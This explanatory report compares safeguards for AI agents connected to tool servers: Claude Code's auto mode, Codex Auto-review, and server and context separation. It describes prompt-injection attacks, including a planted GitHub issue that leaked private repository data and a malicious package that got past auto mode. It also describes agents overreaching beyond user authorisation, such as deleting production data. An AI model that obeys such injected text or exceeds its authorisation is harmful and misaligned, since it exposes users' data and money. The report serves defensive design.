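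A company writing rules for its own agents will leave gaps. In the simulation, when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. Adding the human reviewer, with the lower threshold after outsider text, reduced it to 0.80. Human review therefore helps more when the rules are incomplete than when they are nearly perfect, as long as they stop most attacks before the reviewer has to answer.

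### Comparing whole designs

Few studies compare these methods under the same conditions. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system to do so and tested six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. They found that users' answers can significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from a model can make the decisions less demanding. No design did best in every situation. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can compare how well designs work at a given level of user fatigue, but not show how tired real users become.

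Proposals that spare users effort often make it less certain what the client will enforce. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 tried to reduce the work of setting permissions. Five of these enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement, and two defined their rules formally, but none did both. Users of the commercial agents they tested often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not inspect or control very well.

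## Should an automated reviewer take the person's place?

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### How auto mode decides

Many calls never reach the reviewer. The client first applies stored rules, then allows read-only actions such as file searches, along with most edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tool servers go to the reviewer unless a rule has already settled them. An MCP tool's author can mark it as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code then asks the user directly, even if an allow rule covers the call. This helps when the author is honest, but a malicious author would leave the mark out.

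The reviewer works in two stages. A model first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage before release:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
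|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overreach" here means that the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. The second stage lets more of the dangerous calls through but removes most false alarms. Even so, most blocks in ordinary use are probably false alarms. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless calls for each harmful call the agent made. A person asked to approve those 40 calls would soon stop reading the prompts. The blocks go to the agent instead, which can usually find another way to do the task.

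The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The client removes the agent's explanations, because an agent influenced by an attacker could argue persuasively for a harmful call. It also removes tool results, so text that outsiders put in them doesn't reach the reviewer directly. If the agent tries to send a password file to an unknown address, the reviewer can block the call without knowing which web page prompted it.

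When an agent cancels a job that the user never mentioned by number, a reviewer that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. It missed the least when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The documentation describes this input for reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's own model requests.

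A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an injection attempt, the check adds a warning to the agent's context and passes the result on. The agent still reads the attacker's text and may obey it, though the warning makes this less likely. If the agent does obey, the reviewer may still block the resulting call.

### What the user can permit

The reviewer's rules are written in ordinary English. By default, it trusts the project folder and the code repositories connected to it, and treats every other destination as external. Anthropic's configuration guide divides the blocking rules into hard and soft denials. Hard denials, which include the rule against data theft, apply whatever the user says in the conversation. Soft denials cover destructive actions that a user might want, such as overwriting the history of a shared code project (a "force-push").

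To lift a soft denial, the user has to describe the action specifically. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The permission normally covers only that action.

Users can also state restrictions. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. The reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, because the client doesn't store it as a rule. The restriction can therefore disappear when the client condenses older messages in a long session. A firm guarantee requires a deny rule in the settings.

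After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the client returns to manual approval, and the user can resume auto mode by approving the pending action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

The limit matters because a blocked agent can try something else. If each harmful attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. The true figures are probably lower, since a reviewer that blocks one version of an action will often block the next.

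### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer mainly judges Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In their illustrative snapshot of use at OpenAI, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person would have answered three questions instead of 720.

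OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation page for the feature, describes a reviewer that receives more information than the one in auto mode.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and tool-server calls that no rule settles | Calls that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| Agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
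| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

Codex's reviewer can read tool results, so it can check where a job number came from. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Reading tool results also exposes it to text written by outsiders. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it denied 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team added deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses not very serious. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

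Codex uses a tool's annotations or a configured setting to decide whether a call to an MCP server needs approval. A false "read-only" label could therefore let a call run without review, whether the reviewer is automated or a person.

### Tests with hidden instructions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as theft of sensitive data or fraud. Both agents used the same MCP tools to operate a web browser, so the test resembles the use of an agent with tool servers.

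| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic leads with the zero success rate with the reviewer, but the 0.09% rate without it is more informative. If each Claude model faced 720 attempts without the reviewer, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The result is good evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but very weak evidence that the reviewer works.

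The success rate started higher in the Codex tests, at 19.03%, so a reviewer could reduce it more, and it fell by about two thirds. However, the 19.03% comes from a mode that also switches off the sandbox, so the reduction combines the effects of both protections. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change the comparison.

The zero successes in 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario reveals little about untested ones. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of such attacks working at least some of the time. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could keep adjusting to the current model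 and its reviewer might do better.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The test measured whether the reviewer recognised the harmful action, regardless of how well the agent would have resisted. Apollo shared some of the missed attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

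Some of that improvement comes from attacks that Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set that Apollo withheld, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how often the reviewer fails for a typical user.

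### Overreach in real and simulated work

An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. Anthropic looked for such cases in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

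This is closer to real use than any of the staged tests, but users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. Including only flagged sessions could also distort the comparison in either direction.

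Auto mode did much worse in an independent experiment from April 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left some doubt about what the user had authorised. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's similar jobs. Across the 128 requests, the agent took 142 actions that affected something the request didn't cover, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

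Of those 115, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored data in project files, so editing a file could have the same effect as deleting the data. That is less common in real systems, where a project folder mostly contains code that the user can restore. But the reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

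The researchers warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The figures are also dated, since the reviewer's default model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and its current rules block changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. The experiment still shows which kind of request a reviewer handles worst, and such requests are common in ordinary work.

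### Harm that the reviewer can't see

A reviewer that reads only a command can miss what the command will do. The same standard clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much this matters.

On 682 tasks with various risks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On 102 tasks in which the harm lay inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The agent and the reviewing model came from companies other than Anthropic, so these percentages reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

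A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the researchers' own reviewing model read only the conversation, it let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the twins. It couldn't tell a dangerous task from its twin because the difference was in code it hadn't read.

Caper first runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the program tried to connect to the internet. If the model allows the command, the client keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The method suits commands on the user's own computer. A client can't try out an email or a payment and then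 take it back, so for most remote tool servers the method would need a preview from the server, as EffectGuard does.

Willison raised the same difficulty in August, in a comment on the new default. In Willison's example, a third-party software package contains instructions for the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, and that program steals all the data it can reach. The user asked for the tests, and fetching extra files for them is ordinary work. Auto mode has a default rule against downloading code and running it, but developers install outside packages all the time. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent such a theft.

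Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run harmful code in auto mode in most attempts. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) adds that in a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but the reviewer blocked it from doing so. The samples were very small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Claude never mistook a stranger's instructions for the user's, so the result doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs test, but it does mean that a near-perfect score against hidden instructions covers only part of the danger.

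Willison and Rehberger both conclude that users should limit what an agent can access, for example with a sandbox, because such limits apply even if the reviewer misses an attack.

### Who knows what the user wants

A better reviewing model would not overcome Wang and colleagues' objection that only the user can supply what a request leaves out. Suppose an agent is fixing a web application and tries to read the computer's password file. A rule that limits the agent to the project folder would block the read every time, whereas a reviewing model would have to guess whether the file is relevant, which depends on how the user has set up the system and how much risk they accept. Wang and colleagues add that using one model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the reviewer.

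Anthropic's own analysis supports the point about intent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. Ji and colleagues tested this kind of request. Auto mode may add to the problem, because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Wang and colleagues instead recommend that the client look for ambiguities before the task starts, while the user is still thinking about it.

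The objection about manipulation is also partly valid. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Codex's reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees. Keeping tool results away from the reviewer, as auto mode does, reduces the risk of manipulation but can't eliminate it, because the agent writes the calls that the reviewer reads. But people can be manipulated too, as Anthropic's internal exercise with a malicious prompt showed.

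Anthropic bases its case on how people behave. Users may be the only ones who know their intentions, but this helps only if they consider those intentions before clicking "allow". In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic's claim is also more modest than its announcement of the new default might suggest. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It recommended the feature to people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful review isn't worth the effort.

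Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. They found no product in April 2026 that automatically checked actions against the user's intent. That finding predates the August default, and it was already doubtful because Anthropic had offered auto mode as an option since March. The argument about missing information doesn't depend on the finding.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes, and Wang and colleagues accept that a model can filter out calls that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The two sides disagree mainly about the calls in between. Wang and colleagues would send these to the user. Auto mode lets the reviewer decide them, and the user usually learns of a decision only if the reviewer blocks the call. The evidence favours an automated reviewer for the many routine calls, because people quickly stop paying attention to them. When a call's safety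 depends on something the user never said, a stricter model or a quick approval click helps little, and the client should ask the user a specific question.

Some users already divide the work this way. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic chose to profile these customers, so they don't represent users in general. Their choice still makes sense for tool servers, because a message to a colleague is hard to take back and its sender knows best whether it should go out. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for such an action produces a prompt even in auto mode, and the automated reviewer can handle the remaining calls.

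## How does separating trusted from untrusted servers limit the damage?

Context separation is meant to make a harmful call impossible, whereas approval and automated review happen after the model has proposed one. If an agent reads a stranger's message in a context that has no payment tool, the message can't cause a payment, even if the model follows its instructions and no one is monitoring the agent.

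Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents with narrower jobs. The best models have since become much harder to hijack, so separation will prevent fewer attacks on them than on weaker models, but the protection it gives doesn't depend on how well the model resists.

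For an agent with several tool servers, the method has five steps:

1. Ask of each server whether it returns outsider text, whether it reaches private data or sensitive systems, and whether it can send or change things.
2. Group the servers so that as few groups as possible combine all three.
3. Run each group in its own session, and load only that group's tools.
4. Give each session its own credentials, files and memory.
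5. Require approval in any group that still combines all three.

### Classifying the servers

The three questions follow Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, its actions need human approval or another reliable check. The rule expands the lethal trifecta to include access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and changing things as well as sending data out. It therefore applies to unwanted payments as well as stolen mail. It isn't meant to prevent the agent's own mistakes, or lesser harms such as false information in an answer.

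Whether a server delivers text written by outsiders is a separate question from whether its operator is trustworthy, though the two are easy to confuse. An honest, well-run mail service delivers whatever strangers send. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists support tickets, calendar events, issue trackers and shared documents as other places where an attacker can write. In one of its scenarios, a customer's support ticket contains a request to collect logs from the company's data warehouse and upload them to an outside address. The ticket system and the warehouse both work correctly, and the agent connects them. The NSA likewise advises against trusting a tool's output just because someone has vetted the tool.

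Whether to trust a server should depend on who can write the text it returns. For a company database, that depends on what it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat databases as unsafe sources, especially if other people can modify the data. A table of product codes that only employees edit is probably safe, but a table with customers' comments contains text from outsiders. A table's trust level can also change, for example when someone adds a comments field.

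If a server's operator isn't trustworthy, everything from the server is untrusted, including its tool descriptions. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) connected Claude Desktop to a bank server and to a weather server they had altered. The agent read a researcher's own account balance from the bank server and passed it to the weather server, which sent it out. The client asked the user to confirm each step, and the attack relied on the user agreeing. A weather service handles only public data, so someone who classified servers by the sensitivity of their data would have seen no reason to keep it away from the bank server. Croce and South propose letting users mark a server as "sensitive" and restrict how it works with others.

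Separating trusted from untrusted servers can prevent a lot of damage because few tools are dangerous alone. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. In tests, 487 tools brought in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 could send data out, but only two did all three. Of the 1,062 tools with any of these abilities, 1,043 had just one. These figures may be too low, because another 4,604 tools looked risky from their descriptions but the tests didn't confirm it. The figures also count abilities per tool, and a server that offers several tools can have all three.

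### Five servers and nine routes

Suppose an agent at a small company uses web search, a public issue tracker where anyone can report bugs in the company's software, email, an order database, and a payment service.

| Server | Returns outsider text | Reaches private data or a sensitive system | Can send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | No | Yes, because queries leave the company |
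| Public issue tracker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payments | No | Yes | Yes |

Search, the tracker and email can bring in text written by outsiders, while email, the database and payments are sensitive targets. If all five servers share one context, text from any of the three sources can lead to misuse of any of the three targets, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 routes. For example, text in a search result could lead the agent to misuse payments, or an incoming email could lead it to forward other mail.

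In general, a context with *s* sources and *t* targets has *s* × *t* routes, and the total is the sum over all contexts. A context without sources or without targets adds nothing. The company can therefore group its servers like this:

| Context | Sources | Sensitive targets | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and tracker | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Database and payments | 0 | 2 | 0 |

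Only the route from email to email remains. Email needs its own context because it is both a source and a target. Grouping it with search and the tracker would leave three routes, as would grouping it with the database and payments. Giving each of the five servers its own context would take more effort and still leave one route.

On the remaining route, a person should give approval before the agent sends or deletes mail. Meta discusses the same problem using an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. For most users, checking the draft interferes least with the assistant's purpose. Mail to coworkers needs the check too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected message could ask a coworker to approve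 something or ignore a security alert. They also note that even a vigilant person can miss well-hidden data in a draft.

This arrangement should make approval more effective because the user sees fewer prompts and knows what to look for in them. The company may still want a person to confirm large payments because the agent can make mistakes, although an outsider's text can't have caused those mistakes.

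The count leaves out some smaller harms. A web page could still get the agent to post something embarrassing on the tracker in the company's name. The search session can also leak anything the user types into it, so users should keep confidential details out of it. The count also gives every route equal weight, although a company might accept several routes to a calendar before accepting one to its bank account.

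The example also assumes that neither the database nor the payment service returns text written by outsiders. If the database contains customers' comments, it becomes a fourth source, and a single context would have 12 routes. In the three-context arrangement, those comments could affect both the database and payments, bringing the total to three routes. Moving payments into a fourth context would reduce the total to two. Payment services need the same check, because the payer writes the reference line on an incoming transfer.

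### The NSA's advice on boundaries

In its "Design for boundaries" guidance, the NSA tells organisations to place agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones, each with its own controls. For instance, a privileged model should not accept data from a user-facing plugin without checking it. The agency also suggests grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle. Tools for public data such as weather can go together, while tools that access health records, financial information or other regulated data need separate, explicit access controls.

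The NSA also prefers a local MCP server for private data and recommends a filter on outgoing traffic that permits only specified addresses and access methods. The filter would help even if someone had misclassified a server, because stolen data could still be sent only to those addresses and by those methods.

Grouping servers by sensitivity helps, but it isn't enough. A company that put everything confidential into one zone would place email alongside the database and payments, which leaves three routes open, including the one from a stranger's message to a payment. The NSA separately advises distrusting every tool's output, which addresses this problem, so organisations need to apply both recommendations when they draw their zones.

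### Separating credentials, files and memory

Using trusted and untrusted servers in separate chat windows provides little separation if both windows use the same accounts. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default act as a single user with full access to all tools and data. A session may give the model only a search tool and a project tracker, but if the tracker's key also gives access to confidential projects, an injected instruction can make the agent access them through the tracker.

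Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends giving an agent its own identity with only the permissions its tasks require, and isolating memory and state between agents. Many assistants save notes in memory for later sessions, so if the search session saves an injected instruction as a "user preference", the payment session may load it the next day. Shared folders cause the same problem when one session saves an attachment and another opens it. A session that can run commands on the user's computer may also be able to read the other sessions' keys from their settings files.

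Google Cloud also suggests putting text from outsiders between tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. This may help, but it isn't separation, because the model that reads the text still has all its tools.

Companies can add barriers outside the agent. Narajala and Habler (2025), in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend dedicated network zones for MCP servers and short-lived access tokens that work only for a particular server and purpose. The tokens directly limit what an injected call can do, while the zones mainly limit the damage from a compromised server. Errico and colleagues point out that network isolation offers little protection if one agent can talk to servers on both sides, because the agent carries data between them.

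Many clients can also start a sub-agent, a second model with its own context, to do part of a task. This separates trust levels only if the client limits what the sub-agent returns. If a sub-agent reads a web page and returns a full report to an agent with payment tools, the page's text can still reach those tools in a slightly different form.

### The GitHub case

Splitting by server is too coarse when a single server provides untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such a case with the official server of GitHub, a site where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories.

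Researchers at Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can report an issue in a public repository, and the researchers planted one that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow".

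The tools were trustworthy, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code, so GitHub could not have solved the problem alone by changing the server. The problem came from the access the user had granted. Ntousakis (2026) explains in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* that the user's key determines which repositories the server can reach, and that the same tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Giving the GitHub server its own context would therefore not have prevented the leak.

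The user has to split the credentials as well, by connecting to the same server twice with different keys. The session that handles public issues gets a key that can't access private repositories. If an injected instruction makes the agent request a private file, GitHub refuses the request, however thoroughly the attacker has fooled the model.

Keys alone don't protect the private session, because public issues are open to everyone and the agent could still read them in that session. Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one repository. The client, or a program between it and the server, compares the repository named in each call with the one in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. The rule is simple enough for ordinary software to enforce, but it hinders developers who need code from two repositories at once. It also doesn't help if the private repository itself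 contains text written by outsiders, such as copied third-party code.

Ntousakis suggests dividing the tools instead, with one for public files and one for private files. A client could then withhold the private tool from a session that reads public issues. The server's developer would have to make this change, and the agent would have to choose the correct tool each time. When an agent that works with confidential material needs something from a public source, Ntousakis proposes using a different agent in a separate low-confidentiality session.

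### What may cross between contexts

Complete separation would rule out many useful tasks, so the context that reads text from outsiders usually has to pass some information to the context that acts. The risk depends largely on the form of that information.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets only four kinds of data pass from the untrusted side to the trusted side: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. None of these has room for an instruction. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

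Three agents were built with a quarantined model that reads text from outsiders but can't act, and a second model that acts without access to that text.

- The shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model sees the medians, so a single malicious review has little influence.
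- The calendar agent turns the other person's emails into time slots from a fixed list.
- The bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the scope, and the file and line numbers where the fault may be.

| Agent | Tasks completed without separation | With separation | Successful attacks without separation | With separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
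| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the experiments only confirm that the researchers built it correctly. The effect on usefulness is more informative. The shopping and scheduling agents lost no usefulness, because a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything the acting model needs. The bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer tasks, because bug reports often contain explanations that line numbers can't convey.

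*L3M* (2026) takes the idea further with an agent that sorts bug reports. A sub-agent without access to project files or the network reads the report and can pass the acting agent only one of three allowed words. Each call can therefore transmit at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. An attacker who controlled ten such answers could choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, or about 16 bits. A message of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can hold more than 600 bits, which is plenty for an instruction. The limit assumes that an attacker can't send information through a call's timing or failure. It gives no protection if the acting agent also reads the report.

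Restricted data can still be false. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause the quarantined model to return misleading values. In the five-server example, a forged invoice might lead the email context to pass an amount and an account number to the payment context. Both are plain numbers with no instructions, but they are enough to pay a fraudster. The payment context should therefore compare them with records that outsiders can't change, such as the order in the database and the supplier's account details on file. If they don't match, the client should stop the payment or ask a person.

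Free text is riskier, even when a model has summarized it. That model has read the attacker's words and may repeat the instruction in its summary or write a new one on the attacker's behalf. The NSA describes this danger in chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

Very short text may be an acceptable compromise for some tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a pair of agents in which one reads the outsider text and sends hints to the other, which acts. The reading agent sees what the acting agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing for the next step. On 232 bug-fixing tasks, the pair solved 62.5% with hints of up to 100 characters, about the same as an ordinary agent (61.2%). With no communication, the acting agent solved none, because it never learned what the bug was. But on one set of tasks in a simulated Slack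 workspace, using hints lowered the success rate from 90.5% to 66.7%.

The hints stopped nearly all of the standard test attacks, but a few attacks designed for this system succeeded. Longer hints made the agent more useful but raised the risk. Hu and colleagues rely on strong models being hard to hijack with a short text. They add a detector that checks each hint, but they offer no guarantee. The design roughly doubled the running cost in their bug-fixing tests.

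A client could choose the form of the data it passes on based on what the receiving context can do. Short hints seem reasonable for a coding agent if a person will review its changes before anyone uses them. A context that can make payments should accept only numbers and fixed choices.

### Patterns for reading untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent that limit what untrusted text can do. The most restrictive is the action-selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It suits a customer-service assistant that only has to find the right link, but an agent that can't read results can do little else. Two others have the agent commit to a plan or write a program before it reads any untrusted text. The other three are especially relevant to keeping contexts separate.

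In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model examines each document, and a later step combines the answers. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. For each file, a model answers only whether it is an invoice. Software collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes the email without reading them. An attacker can get a malicious file included, as they could with a convincing fake invoice, but can't use it to make the agent send other files.

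The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, lets the acting model handle text without reading it. If a quarantined model finds an email address in a web page, the software stores the address in a variable and gives the acting model only the variable's name. The acting model can ask to send a message to the address in that variable, and the software fills in the address when it sends the message. Instructions in the page can't affect the acting model's choice of action, but they can affect which address is stored, so the message may go to the wrong person.

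The calendar agent uses the same method for a meeting's description, which the acting model adds to the calendar without reading. The description is still text from an outsider, so any agent that later reads the calendar has to treat it as untrusted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the dual-LLM pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the assistant shouldn't take new instructions from incoming mail anyway. But an injected message can still influence a reply the quarantined model drafts, and the draft may contain private information or another injection aimed at the recipient. The approval prompt for outgoing mail therefore has to show the final text, after the software has filled in every variable.

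Context minimisation deals with instructions that the user may have pasted into their own message without noticing. The agent turns the message into a precise request, such as a database query. The client then deletes the message from the context before the model sees the results and writes its answer. The agent loses any detail that isn't in the request, so the answer may be less helpful.

The researchers recommend combining several patterns, since no single pattern is likely to be enough for every task. They also present the patterns as designs for particular applications. This makes the patterns less useful to people who use MCP because it lets one agent work with almost anything, and who can't say in advance what they will ask it to do.

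### What separation costs

Some tasks need information from several contexts. A shop owner might ask the agent to refund every customer who complained by email about a late delivery. The email session can extract the order numbers, and a separate session can look up each order, confirm that it was late and refund the original amount. This works because an order number is enough to identify the case. If the owner asks for refunds to everyone with a good reason, the decision depends on the complaints themselves, and the owner will probably have to decide.

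Even when a task can be divided, someone has to decide which fields may pass between the parts. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a suitable set for their bug-fixing agent, which they list as a limitation of the method. A company can justify that work for a task it performs a thousand times a month, but can hardly justify it for a task it performs once. A client could avoid a fixed split by labelling text by trust level as it arrives, but it would have to keep those labels accurate throughout the session.

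Users also have to set things up more than once. They may need two connections to GitHub, each with its own key, and may have to repeat their preferences in each session because the memories are separate. This encourages shortcuts, such as using one key with broad access everywhere. Errico and colleagues add that MCP lets people without technical training connect systems that an engineer would once have reviewed, and that these users may not realise how much access they are granting. Ready-made groups from the client's developer or the company's administrator would probably protect them better than having to answer the three questions themselves.

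People can undo the separation by copying text from one session to another. An employee who reads a supplier's email in one session may paste it into the payment session and write "please deal with this". The supplier's text then arrives as part of the user's own message, which the model has more reason to follow than a tool result. This risk is likely to grow as the separation becomes more inconvenient. Neither Jacob and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested their designs with human users, so their results don't cover it.

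A client can make moving data safely between sessions easier than copying and pasting it. It could offer a button that transfers only certain fields, such as the invoice number and the amount, and shows them to the user first. If someone still pastes a long passage into a sensitive session, the client could prompt them for its source and open a session without payment tools if they name an email or a web page.

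## Can a client track trust within one session instead of splitting it?

A user who splits servers between sessions has to decide in advance which ones belong together. A client could instead keep every server in one session, record where each piece of data came from, and refuse a call only when that data makes the call dangerous. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in 1976. Ordinary software keeps the records where injected instructions can't alter them.

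### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which records who may see it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. Researchers usually call these confidentiality and integrity. In the simplest version, data is either public or private, and either trusted or untrusted. A company's internal price list is private and trusted, a web page is public and untrusted, and a customer's email is private and untrusted.

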